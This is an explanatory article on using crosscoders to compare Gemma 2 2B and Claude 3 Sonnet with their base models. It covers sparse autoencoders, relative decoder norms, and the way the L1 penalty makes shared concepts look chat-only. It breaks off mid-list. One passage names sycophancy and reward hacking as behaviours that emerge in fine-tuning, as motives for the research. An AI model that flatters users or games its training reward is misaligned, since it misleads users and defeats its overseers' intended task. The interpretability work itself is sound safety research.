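# Crosscoder comparison of base and chat models: finding the features that chat-tuning added

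## Base models, chat models and the idea of comparing their insides

Model diffing is the study of how two versions of a neural network differ internally. A typical pair is a language model before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The two have the same layers and vocabulary but behave very differently. The crosscoder, a method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2024, learns one dictionary of concepts from the internal activity of both models. Some entries seem to belong only to the chat model, which makes them candidates for what the chat training added.

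### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. If it is given a question, it may answer, but it may just as easily write more questions, because some text consists of lists of questions.

Much of the crosscoder work uses Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google DeepMind released in both a base and a chat version. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes how both were made. The base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of web documents, code and science articles. At each position, it learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to the possible next tokens, which provide more information than the single token that actually followed.

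Chat-tuning followed in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good responses to prompts, with most of the responses written by the teacher. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate reward model, fitted to labeled preferences between answers, scored the model's responses, and training pushed the model toward responses with higher scores. The team also averaged the models from the two stages. They deliberately kept some examples of hedging and refusing in the data because these made the model less likely to invent facts. So at least some of the differences a comparison might find, such as a tendency to refuse, are intended.

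Chat-tuning also teaches the model a format. A conversation has speakers and turns, but a language model receives only a single sequence of tokens, so developers add special tokens, called template tokens, to mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. For the message "Knock knock.", from the sample dialogue in the Gemma report, the chat model receives a marker for the beginning of the text, a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the message itself, a marker that closes the turn, another line break, the turn-opening marker again, the word "model", and a last line break. The model then writes its reply, "Who's there?", and ends it by producing the turn-closing marker itself. The tokens between the message and the reply are the same whatever the user wrote.

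A base model can process the same row of tokens. In the later Gemma 3 family, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), base and chat models share one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which reserves certain control tokens for the chat format. The base model ends its text with a plain end-of-text marker, while the chat model uses the marker that closes a turn. Because the tokenizer is shared, researchers can run identical input through both models and line up the results token by token, but the base model had little or no chance to learn about the template tokens.

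### Activations and the residual stream

As a model processes text, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer changes that list. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a list of 2,304 numbers per token, so we can picture the activations at a given token and layer as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

The running list is known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's initial embedding (the list that the model starts from) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, which is how earlier layers pass information to later ones. A snapshot of the stream halfway through the model therefore holds all the information about a token that the first half has passed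 on. Studies of base and chat models usually take their snapshot near the midpoint, which is layer 13 for Gemma 2 2B.

We have no reason to expect each number in such a snapshot of the residual stream to have its own meaning, with entry 817 standing for French, say, and entry 818 for sarcasm. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every entry.

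Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are more promising, but they too tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colors and only two dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so some of the three colors' directions have to overlap. Similarly, when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

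*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature present on the same input, an effect it calls interference. Interference stays tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together. In the extreme case, two features can share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. If the features are rare enough, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers each of them almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

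*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from a team at Anthropic, demonstrated superposition in very small networks, where the features settled into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, but the team found it very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since a neuron can also respond to several features when those features are exactly at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. Either way, one should look for directions in the space of activations rather than single neurons.

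### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without researchers having to name them in advance. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and set out the standard recipe.

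The autoencoder first encodes the activation vector x by computing one number for each entry in its dictionary. These entries are the latents (Templeton and colleagues call them features), and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of x. For latent i, the number is fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

Next, only a few latents may stay active. Training enforces this with an L1 penalty, a cost that grows with how strongly the latents activate, so that a latent has to earn its keep. (Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the strongest few.)

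The last step is to decode. Each latent has a decoder vector dᵢ, a direction in the space of activations, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many tokens, where λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the decoder length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could make every activation tiny and every decoder vector huge, which would reduce the penalty to almost zero without changing the reconstruction.

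A toy case shows the parts at work. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, x = (x₁, x₂), and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder compute x₁ − x₂ + 1 for A, 2 − x₁ for B and 5x₂ − 15 for C, with negative results set to zero, and let the constant b be zero. Four tokens then give:

| Token | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
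|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | A = 5 | (5, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | B = 2 | (0, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | C = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | A = 1, C = 5 | (4, 4) | 0 |

The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the dictionary misses. It is (0, 1) on the first token and zero on the third. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which here is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. The fraction of variance explained compares the errors with how much the activations vary. The average activation is (3, 3), and the squared distances from it are 8, 9, 1 and 2, which add up to 20. The squared errors add up to 2, so the dictionary explains 1 − 2/20, or 90%, of the variance.

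Token 3 shows interference. A plain readout along A's direction would give 3 there, although A has nothing to do with that token. The encoder avoids this error because it subtracts x₂ before it sets negative values to zero. Token 2 shows a side effect of the penalty. An activation of 3 for latent B would fit perfectly, but with λ = 2 its penalty would be 6. An activation of 2 has a penalty of 4 and an error of 1, so its total is lower, at 5, even though it is the wrong value.

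Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and on images of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others activated on abstract things such as sarcasm or errors in code. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

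A neat description of a latent is only a hypothesis about the model. Shi and colleagues stress that the network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well. They also cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. To support a claim about what a latent does, researchers need to intervene by changing its activation and observing the effect on the model's output.

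### Reviewing the changes instead of the whole

Even a good dictionary of one model's features leaves a researcher with millions of entries and no obvious place to begin. Model diffing narrows the search to what differs between two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. As far as they know, OpenAI's Clarity team, which included their co-author Chris Olah, was the first to state the problem of model diffing, in 2018. The idea comes from software, where reviewers check an updated program by reading a "diff", the list of lines that changed, rather than the whole program. One might hope to review the safety of a new model in the same way, by looking at how it differs from a version already in use. Anthropic has since illustrated the analogy with a reviewer who has 50 changed lines to check instead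 of a million lines of code.

Researchers had long compared neural networks, but Lindsey and colleagues note that much of the older work compared entire representations and often produced an overall similarity score. A score showing that two models are 95% alike doesn't identify what is in the other 5%, which is the part that matters for a safety review.

The main argument for diffing a chat model against its base is that fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, the long first phase in which the model acquires its general knowledge. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the full model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) make a second argument,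 using a popular picture of chat-tuning as a friendly mask on a strange creature. They argue that diffing lets researchers study the mask without first having to understand the creature. Many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers emerge during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task). Dumas, Minder and Nanda concede that base models can probably show such behaviors too, and that fine-tuning may change how often they occur and what triggers them rather than create them.

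The compute argument is weaker than it used to be. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a much larger family of models, describes an increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the more training a model gets after pretraining, the less safely we can assume that little has changed. Even a small amount of training can cause large or messy changes inside a model. It still seems reasonable to me to assume, without proof, that little changed in a 2-billion-parameter chat model from 2024.

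One view is that chat-tuning creates new concepts. A base model has not been trained to talk with users, so it might have no internal direction for "this person is asking about me" or "I should decline this", and chat-tuning would have to build one. A diff would then find directions in the chat model's activations that have no counterpart in the base model. Another view is that chat-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts. The base model's training data includes many refusals, interviews and customer-service transcripts, so chat-tuning might only change when the existing concepts become active and what effect they have. A diff would then find the same directions in both models, but active on different tokens or more strongly.

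Earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already learned, though Minder and colleagues judge that conclusive evidence is still missing. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes to a mostly unchanged model, and they built their comparison to find the features a model had learned or forgotten in the process. Training a separate SAE on each model would make this awkward. Because the training is partly random, the same concept can end up in different entries of the two dictionaries, or be split across several, and someone would have to match them up afterwards. A crosscoder avoids the matching by using one set of latents for both models.

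## How a crosscoder is trained on two models and how chat-only latents are read off

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in and reconstructs several activation vectors at once. Lindsey and colleagues first designed it for the layers of a single model, where one concept often persists through many layers and a separate dictionary for each layer would store it many times. The vectors can also come from two models. To compare a base model with its chat model, researchers run the same text through both, take each model's activation vector at every token from the same layer, and train the crosscoder on these pairs.

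### One set of latents, two decoders

Let xᵇ be the base model's activation vector on a token and xᶜ the chat model's. The encoder uses both vectors to compute a single activation strength for each latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᵇ · xᵇ + wᵢᶜ · xᶜ + bᵢ)

Here wᵢᵇ and wᵢᶜ are learned weight vectors and bᵢ is a learned constant. Both models share a single activation strength for each latent on each token, even if only one model's activation vector caused the latent to activate.

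What the models do get is a decoder each:

x̂ᵇ = mᵇ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵇ

x̂ᶜ = mᶜ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᶜ

The vectors dᵢᵇ and dᵢᶜ are latent i's decoder vectors for the base and chat models, and mᵇ and mᶜ are learned constant vectors. A latent's two decoder vectors can differ in direction, length or both. So any difference in how the models represent a concept must appear in the decoders.

Training adjusts all of these numbers together to minimize the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

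‖xᵇ − x̂ᵇ‖² + ‖xᶜ − x̂ᶜ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶜ‖)

The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors for the two models, weighted equally. The third is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ as before. For each active latent, the penalty adds the latent's activation strength times the combined length of its two decoder vectors.

A crosscoder is very close to an ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined into one long vector (4,608 numbers for Gemma 2 2B). Minder and colleagues show that such an SAE has the same encoder and decoder formulas. Only the penalty differs, because the SAE penalizes the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖dᵢᵇ‖² + ‖dᵢᶜ‖²), while the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths. According to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), penalizing the sum encourages latents that contribute to only one model.

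Suppose, for instance, that activations have two dimensions, and that on some token the base model's activation is (4, 0) and the chat model's is (4, 3). The crosscoder has two latents. Latent A has the decoder vector (1, 0) for both models, and its encoder averages the models' first numbers and subtracts 1. Latent B has the decoder vector (0, 1) for the chat model and (0, 0) for the base model, and its encoder takes the chat model's second number and subtracts 1. With λ = 2 and both constant vectors at zero, the result is:

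| Latent | Activation | Added to base | Added to chat | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 × (1 + 1) = 12 |
| B | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 × 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 |

The reconstructions are (3, 0) for the base model and (3, 2) for the chat model. The squared errors are 1 and 2, and the penalties add up to 16, so the loss is 19. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty keeps both activations a little too low for a perfect fit.

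### Comparing the two decoder lengths

In the toy case we can see at a glance that A belongs to both models and B only to the chat model. A real crosscoder has thousands or millions of latents, whose decoder vectors come in all lengths, so researchers need a score. The relative norm difference of a latent is

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dᵇ‖) / max(‖dᶜ‖, ‖dᵇ‖))

where "norm" is another word for length. Dividing by the longer of the two lengths removes the latent's overall scale. The score is 1 if the base vector has zero length, 0 if the chat vector has zero length, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues sort latents into three bands. They call a latent base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. The ranges in between have no label.

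Three invented latents:

| Base length | Chat length | Calculation | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | ½ × (1 + 1.9 / 2.0) | 0.975 | chat-only |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | ½ × (1 + 0.1 / 1.0) | 0.55 | shared |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | ½ × (1 + 0.5 / 1.0) | 0.75 | none |

Swapping the two lengths turns Δ into 1 − Δ, so a latent with a base length of 2.0 and a chat length of 0.1 has Δ = 0.025 and counts as base-only.

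A latent is chat-only if its base vector is at most one fifth as long as its chat vector, and shared if the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. These labels depend on cut-offs that researchers choose after training, and "chat-only" includes latents whose base vector is short but not zero. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders with a cap on the number of active latents instead of an L1 penalty. They report that a decoder vector practically never has a length of exactly zero in a standard crosscoder.

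Many studies use a slightly different score, the chat vector's share of the total length, ‖dᶜ‖ / (‖dᵇ‖ + ‖dᶜ‖). It also runs from 0 to 1 with equal lengths at 0.5, so the two are easy to confuse. But a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter for the share, because the base vector can be at most one ninth as long as the chat vector. A latent with a base length of 0.15 and a chat length of 1 would be chat-only by the first score (0.925) but not by the share (0.87). *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses the share, although it too has dropped the L1 penalty.

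Neither score depends on the direction of the decoder vectors. A latent whose two vectors are equally long but point opposite ways still scores 0.5 and counts as shared. To catch such cases, researchers also compute the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

### The first comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

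In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model to see whether the latents would separate into shared and model-specific ones. When they plotted the relative decoder lengths, they found three obvious clusters. Almost all the latents were shared. Between four and five thousand were specific to the base model and a similar number to the chat model, each less than half a percent of the total.

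The clean separation was surprising because nothing in the method requires latents to fall into three groups. The team saw the same pattern in a crosscoder that compared activations just before and just after a block of neurons inside a single model. The latents present only after that block looked like concepts the block had computed, so it was natural to interpret the chat model's cluster in a similar way.

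For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the latent stands for the same concept in both models. For a few thousand, the two vectors had low or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way for these latents, but they did not investigate further.

Most of the model-specific latents were not readily interpretable. The team picked out a few that had a clear meaning and seemed to fit what chat-tuning does, but acknowledged that these examples were cherry-picked. When they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it, they often found clear ones, and they described the overall picture as mixed. They also asked readers to treat the whole note like results shared at a lab meeting. The cluster of several thousand mostly hard-to-interpret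 latents could reflect real but complicated differences between the models, or could be partly a product of the method.

### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers could not examine these latents. Later the same month, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained a smaller crosscoder, with 16,384 latents, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released it. Readers can follow the training in detail in their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*.

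The program runs both models on the same sequences of 1,024 tokens and records each model's residual stream near the middle. It discards the beginning-of-text token that starts each sequence because its activations tend to be abnormally large. It then rescales each model's activations so that their average length is 48, the square root of 2,304. The program stores roughly 500,000 pairs of activations, one from each model for the same token, and shuffles them so that each training batch of 4,096 pairs mixes tokens from many documents. Training on 400 million tokens takes about 98,000 batches. The penalty weight λ rises from zero to its full value of 2 over the first 5% of batches, so the latents can begin to form before the sparsity penalty becomes strong.

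The rescaling step affects the relative norm difference. If one model's activations are generally longer, its decoder vectors must be longer too, and every latent's score moves toward that model. In Minder and colleagues' own crosscoders for the same two models, the chat model's activations were larger, and the whole distribution of scores shifted toward the chat side.

The crosscoder had an L0 (active latents per token) of 81 and explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations. Kissane and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions, which recovered about 95% of the predictive performance lost when the activations are set to zero. The crosscoder missed a fair amount, but its results were in the usual range for SAEs.

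The three clusters appeared again. By Minder and colleagues' later count, the 16,384 latents divide as follows:

| Group | Latents | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 | 1.6% |
| Base-only | 98 | 0.6% |
| Shared | 14,652 | 89.4% |
| Other | 1,369 | 8.4% |

Kissane and colleagues estimated about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents. Their code uses the share of total length, which is stricter at the same cut-off and may well explain why their numbers are lower.

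The vast majority of shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors. This alignment must have come from training, because the code starts each latent with two random decoder vectors of equal length but unrelated direction.

Lindsey and colleagues found about as many latents on the base side as on the chat side, but this did not replicate in the Gemma crosscoder, which has nearly three times as many on the chat side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, kept finding near-equal numbers in their own models. But when they made synthetic activations for two imaginary models with known concepts, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions instead of defaulting to equal numbers. They concluded that the balance probably came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup.

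They also suggested, more specifically, that chat-tuning might change the contexts in which a concept is active. For example, the base model might have a concept for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model has a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. To simulate this, they generated data in which both models drew on the same pool of concepts, but some concepts were seldom active in both at the same time. The crosscoder represented those concepts with model-specific latents, in equal numbers for each model. If something similar happens in real models, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent can both represent one concept that chat-tuning has altered.

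### Choices that affect the result

A crosscoder can only learn concepts that occur in its training text. Kissane and colleagues therefore used half general text from the Pile, a large public collection, and half conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats with language models. Minder and colleagues combined the same chats with web pages, and Jiralerspong and Bricken also use equal parts of web and chat text. The mix changes for models tuned for other purposes. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which studies the effects of later training, pairs 200 million tokens of mathematical, scientific and programming reasoning with 200 million tokens of general text. It shuffles the two sets together because the order could bias a crosscoder trained on one after the other.

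Most model-specific latents, at least in Anthropic's models, do not depend on having conversations in the crosscoder's training data. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder without any chat transcripts, the number of these latents fell by only about 20%.

Minder and colleagues chose the usual middle layer because they expect the richest representations there. But a crosscoder trained on one layer can't detect a difference that arises later in the model, and they make no claims about other layers.

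The chat template is a harder problem. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model. Giving the template only to the chat model would have made the two models process different tokens, so their activations would no longer have lined up. They instead used the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" for both models. They were unsure about this choice because they suspected that some chat-specific concepts are most active on the template tokens they had left out.

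The number of chat-only latents depends partly on how the chat template is handled. Minder and colleagues kept Gemma's template in their own L1 crosscoder and found that 3,176 of its 73,728 latents were chat-only. That is 4.3%, against 1.6% in the replication, which left the template out. Many of their chat-only latents are mainly active on template tokens, so they think the missing template could be one reason for the replication's lower count, along with its smaller dictionary. For the Llama 3 models, they replaced some template tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and number signs, because the original tokens have very different initial embeddings in the base and chat versions.

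Training also requires choosing an initial length for the decoder vectors. Kissane and colleagues used 0.08. Minder and colleagues used 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for a second one with a different sparsity rule, though the second type needed 0.3 on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Minder and colleagues call this setting crucial for convergence and advise others to tune it, as there doesn't seem to be a formula for it.

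In both teams' setups, a latent's two decoder vectors start with equal norms, so its relative norm difference starts at 0.5. A chat-only latent is one whose base vector shrank relative to its chat vector during training.

### From a missing vector to a missing concept

The most obvious reason for a base vector to shrink is that the base model lacks the concept. In the toy case above, latent B had no base vector. If we gave it one, say (0, c) with c greater than zero, the base reconstruction would become (3, 2c), while the true activation is (4, 0). The squared error would rise by 4c² and the penalty by 4c, so training would push c back to zero.

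Early readers of the crosscoder results also drew the reverse conclusion, that if a latent's base vector had zero length, the base model lacked the concept and chat-tuning had added it. The three clusters seemed to sort the concepts automatically. Dumas and colleagues recall that comparing the lengths "seemed like a principled way" to find what fine-tuning adds.

The argument from the loss shows that a concept the base model lacks will end up without a base vector. But inferring the converse, that a latent without a base vector stands for a concept the base model lacks, also requires assuming that training never removes the base vector of a concept the base model has.

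## How the sparsity penalty makes shared features look chat-only

Training can remove a latent's base vector even when the base model has the concept. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts, traces this problem to the L1 penalty and describes two ways it can happen. In complete shrinkage, the penalty drives a latent's base vector to zero although the base model contains the concept, usually in a weaker form. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores a shared concept as a chat-only latent, while other latents carry the same concept for the base model. In both cases the latent can get a relative norm difference of 1, as a latent for a new concept would.

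Relatively few of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues had run into the same problem with Claude 3 Sonnet. This was already a reason to doubt that chat-tuning had created all these concepts. If it had, we would expect more of them to resemble something that chat-tuning teaches.

### Adding the two lengths or measuring them together

The crosscoder penalizes the sum of the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. An ordinary SAE on the joined activations would penalize the length of the joined decoder vector, called the stacked norm. If the two vectors have lengths 3 and 4, the sum is 7 and the stacked norm is 5.

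The choice of penalty matters most when one vector is short. Suppose the chat vector has length 1. Lengthening the base vector from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but it raises the stacked norm only from 1 to about 1.005, a twentieth as much. Because the sum rises at the same rate however short the base vector is, the base vector stays above zero only if lengthening it reduces the reconstruction error by some minimum amount. Under the stacked norm, almost any improvement is enough, because the penalty barely rises when the base vector is near zero. Minder and colleagues plotted the direction in which each penalty pushes the two lengths during training and saw that the sum pushes one of them to zero much more quickly.

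Lindsey and colleagues write that the stacked norm might seem the natural choice, but they preferred the sum because they wanted to uncover features specific to one model or layer and to have loss values comparable to those of ordinary SAEs. The sum allows this comparison because a latent's penalty equals what two separate SAEs, one for each model, would incur with the same activation and decoder vectors, so a latent that both models use in effect counts twice.

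They also noted that the stacked norm gives a better trade-off than the sum between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, so it may be preferable when nobody needs to find model-specific features. They used the sum in all their experiments. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later called using the sum a key design choice, since a penalty on the stacked norm does not produce model-exclusive features.

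The sparsity penalty encourages one of a latent's two decoder vectors to shrink to zero, yet a zero vector for the base model was the main evidence that chat-tuning had added the concept. The chat-only label alone is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, though some chat-only latents may still represent new concepts.

### Complete shrinkage

A simplified case with a single latent shows how the sum can erase a real concept. Let the latent's activation be 1, and let it stand for a concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Both models represent the concept along the same direction, so only the decoder lengths matter, c for the chat model and b for the base model. With squared error and λ = 1, the loss under the sum penalty is

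(1.0 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + c + b

The two lengths don't interact, so we can minimize over each one separately. For the chat model, the slope of the loss is −2(1.0 − c) + 1, which is zero at c = 0.5. For the base model, the same calculation gives b = −0.1, but a length cannot be negative, so the minimum is at b = 0. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction adds 0.4² = 0.16 of error to the loss, while reconstructing it perfectly would add a penalty of 0.4. The relative norm difference is ½ × (1 + 0.5 / 0.5) = 1, even though the base model has the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

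Under the stacked norm, the loss is

(1.0 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + √(b² + c²)

This penalty shortens the stacked vector (1.0, 0.4) from a length of about 1.08 to 0.58 and keeps its proportions. This gives c ≈ 0.54 and b ≈ 0.21, with a relative norm difference of 0.8, the same as for the true strengths. That score falls between the shared and chat-only bands, which fits a concept that both models have but that is much stronger in one.

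Repeating the calculation for other base strengths, with the chat strength still at 1.0, gives:

| Strength in base model | Base length, sum penalty | Score, sum penalty | Score, stacked norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the sum penalty, every concept with a base strength of 0.5 or less gets a score of exactly 1, and concepts up to 0.6 still get the chat-only label. Even if the true base strengths were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the scores would pile up at the chat-only end. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation into three clusters, which made the early results striking, is an artifact of the loss function rather than a meaningful distinction between the models.

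The toy numbers exaggerate the effect, though. The sum penalty subtracts λ/2 from what a latent adds to each reconstruction, if no other latent overlaps with it. The open replication on Gemma 2 2B used λ = 2 and rescaled activations to an average length of 48, so each latent would lose 1 unit. About 80 latents are active on each token, and a rough calculation suggests that a typical latent adds about 5 units. If a concept contributed 5 units in the chat model and 1 unit or less in the base model, its base vector would vanish. The latent would still count as chat-only if the concept contributed 1.8 units in the base model, because the penalty would leave the base and chat vectors with lengths in the ratio of 0.8 to 4. Without the penalty, the latent would count as chat-only only up to 1 unit.

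By this estimate, complete shrinkage mainly affects concepts that are much weaker in the base model than in the chat model, as Minder and colleagues also expect. Such concepts matter for model diffing because chat-tuning may well strengthen concepts the base model already represents. A crosscoder with the sum penalty could then make a strengthened concept look new.

### Latent decoupling

Decoupling can happen even if a concept is equally strong in both models. It arises when the models represent the concept in the same direction but on different, partly overlapping sets of texts. Suppose the concept is "declining a request", and that it has strength 10 wherever it occurs:

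| Text | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A company rejects a job applicant | 10 | 10 |
| A user asks a chatbot for help with a crime | 0 | 10 |
| An official declines to answer a reporter | 10 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues write the concept's activation in each model as the sum of a common part and an exclusive part:

f_chat = f_shared + f_chat-exclusive

f_base = f_shared + f_base-exclusive

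The dictionary that is easiest to interpret would have three latents for this concept. A shared latent would be active on the rejection letter, a chat-only latent on the chatbot request, and a base-only latent on the official's reply. Each label would be correct on every token where its latent is active.

But a crosscoder can achieve the same reconstruction with two latents. A chat-only latent is active on the two texts where the chat model represents the concept, and a base-only latent is active on the two texts where the base model represents it. Both latents are active on the rejection letter, and each reconstructs the concept for one model.

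The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries. Suppose all nonzero decoder vectors have length 1 and λ = 1. On the rejection letter, the penalty for the shared latent is 10 × (1 + 1) = 20. For the pair, it is 10 × (0 + 1) for the chat-only latent plus 10 × (1 + 0) for the base-only latent, which also totals 20. The penalty on each of the other two texts is 10 with either dictionary. The pair uses two active latents on the rejection letter instead of one, but the L1 penalty depends on activations and decoder lengths, not on the number of active latents.

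This is a side effect of making the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. The sparsity penalty counts a shared latent once for each model, so the total is the same as for a pair of separate latents, one for each model.

Limited dictionary space can break the tie in favor of the pair, because two latents take up one entry fewer than three and the crosscoder can use the spare entry to reduce error elsewhere. If the concept occurred on exactly the same texts in both models, a single shared latent would have the advantage, since it could replace the pair. We should therefore expect decoupling mostly where chat-tuning has changed when a concept is active.

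The pair is also easier for the encoder to compute. Its chat-only latent only has to track the concept's strength in the chat model. In the three-latent dictionary, the shared latent has to track the strength the two models share, which is the smaller of their two strengths when these vary from token to token. The encoder computes each latent as a single weighted sum, cut off at zero, which cannot produce this minimum in general.

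Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give an independent example using synthetic data. They knew that their two imaginary models had the same concepts, but concepts that were seldom active in both models at once still ended up as model-specific latents.

The stacked norm would break the tie in favor of the shared latent, whose penalty on the rejection letter would be 10 × √2, or about 14.1, against 20 for the pair. It therefore seems to avoid both artifacts, but the lower penalty for serving both models has a drawback. If the chat model has one concept and the base model an unrelated one on the same tokens, a single latent with two unrelated decoder vectors would also reduce the penalty from 20 to 14.1. The stacked norm therefore favors merging concepts that belong to different models, which may be why it produces no model-exclusive latents in practice.

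A direct limit on the number of active latents, such as BatchTopK, also breaks the tie, because the pair counts as two active latents. Later studies have adopted this kind of limit, including *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026), which compares models of different designs.

### Twin latents in Gemma 2 2B

If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only partner that points the same way. Minder and colleagues looked for such partners in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, which has 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. They compared each chat-only latent's chat decoder vector with each base-only latent's base decoder vector, about 4.6 million pairs. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 in 109 pairs, which they call twins.

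The twins' alignment is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. In the same crosscoder, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent have a similarity above 0.9 in about 90% of cases, so the twins are about as well aligned as the two vectors of a typical shared latent.

Similar directions alone don't show that twins are active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave each pair an activation divergence score, which runs from 0 if the twins are always strongly active together to 1 if they never are. They calculated it as follows:

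1. Multiply each latent's activation by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, so that the scale of the vectors doesn't affect the comparison.
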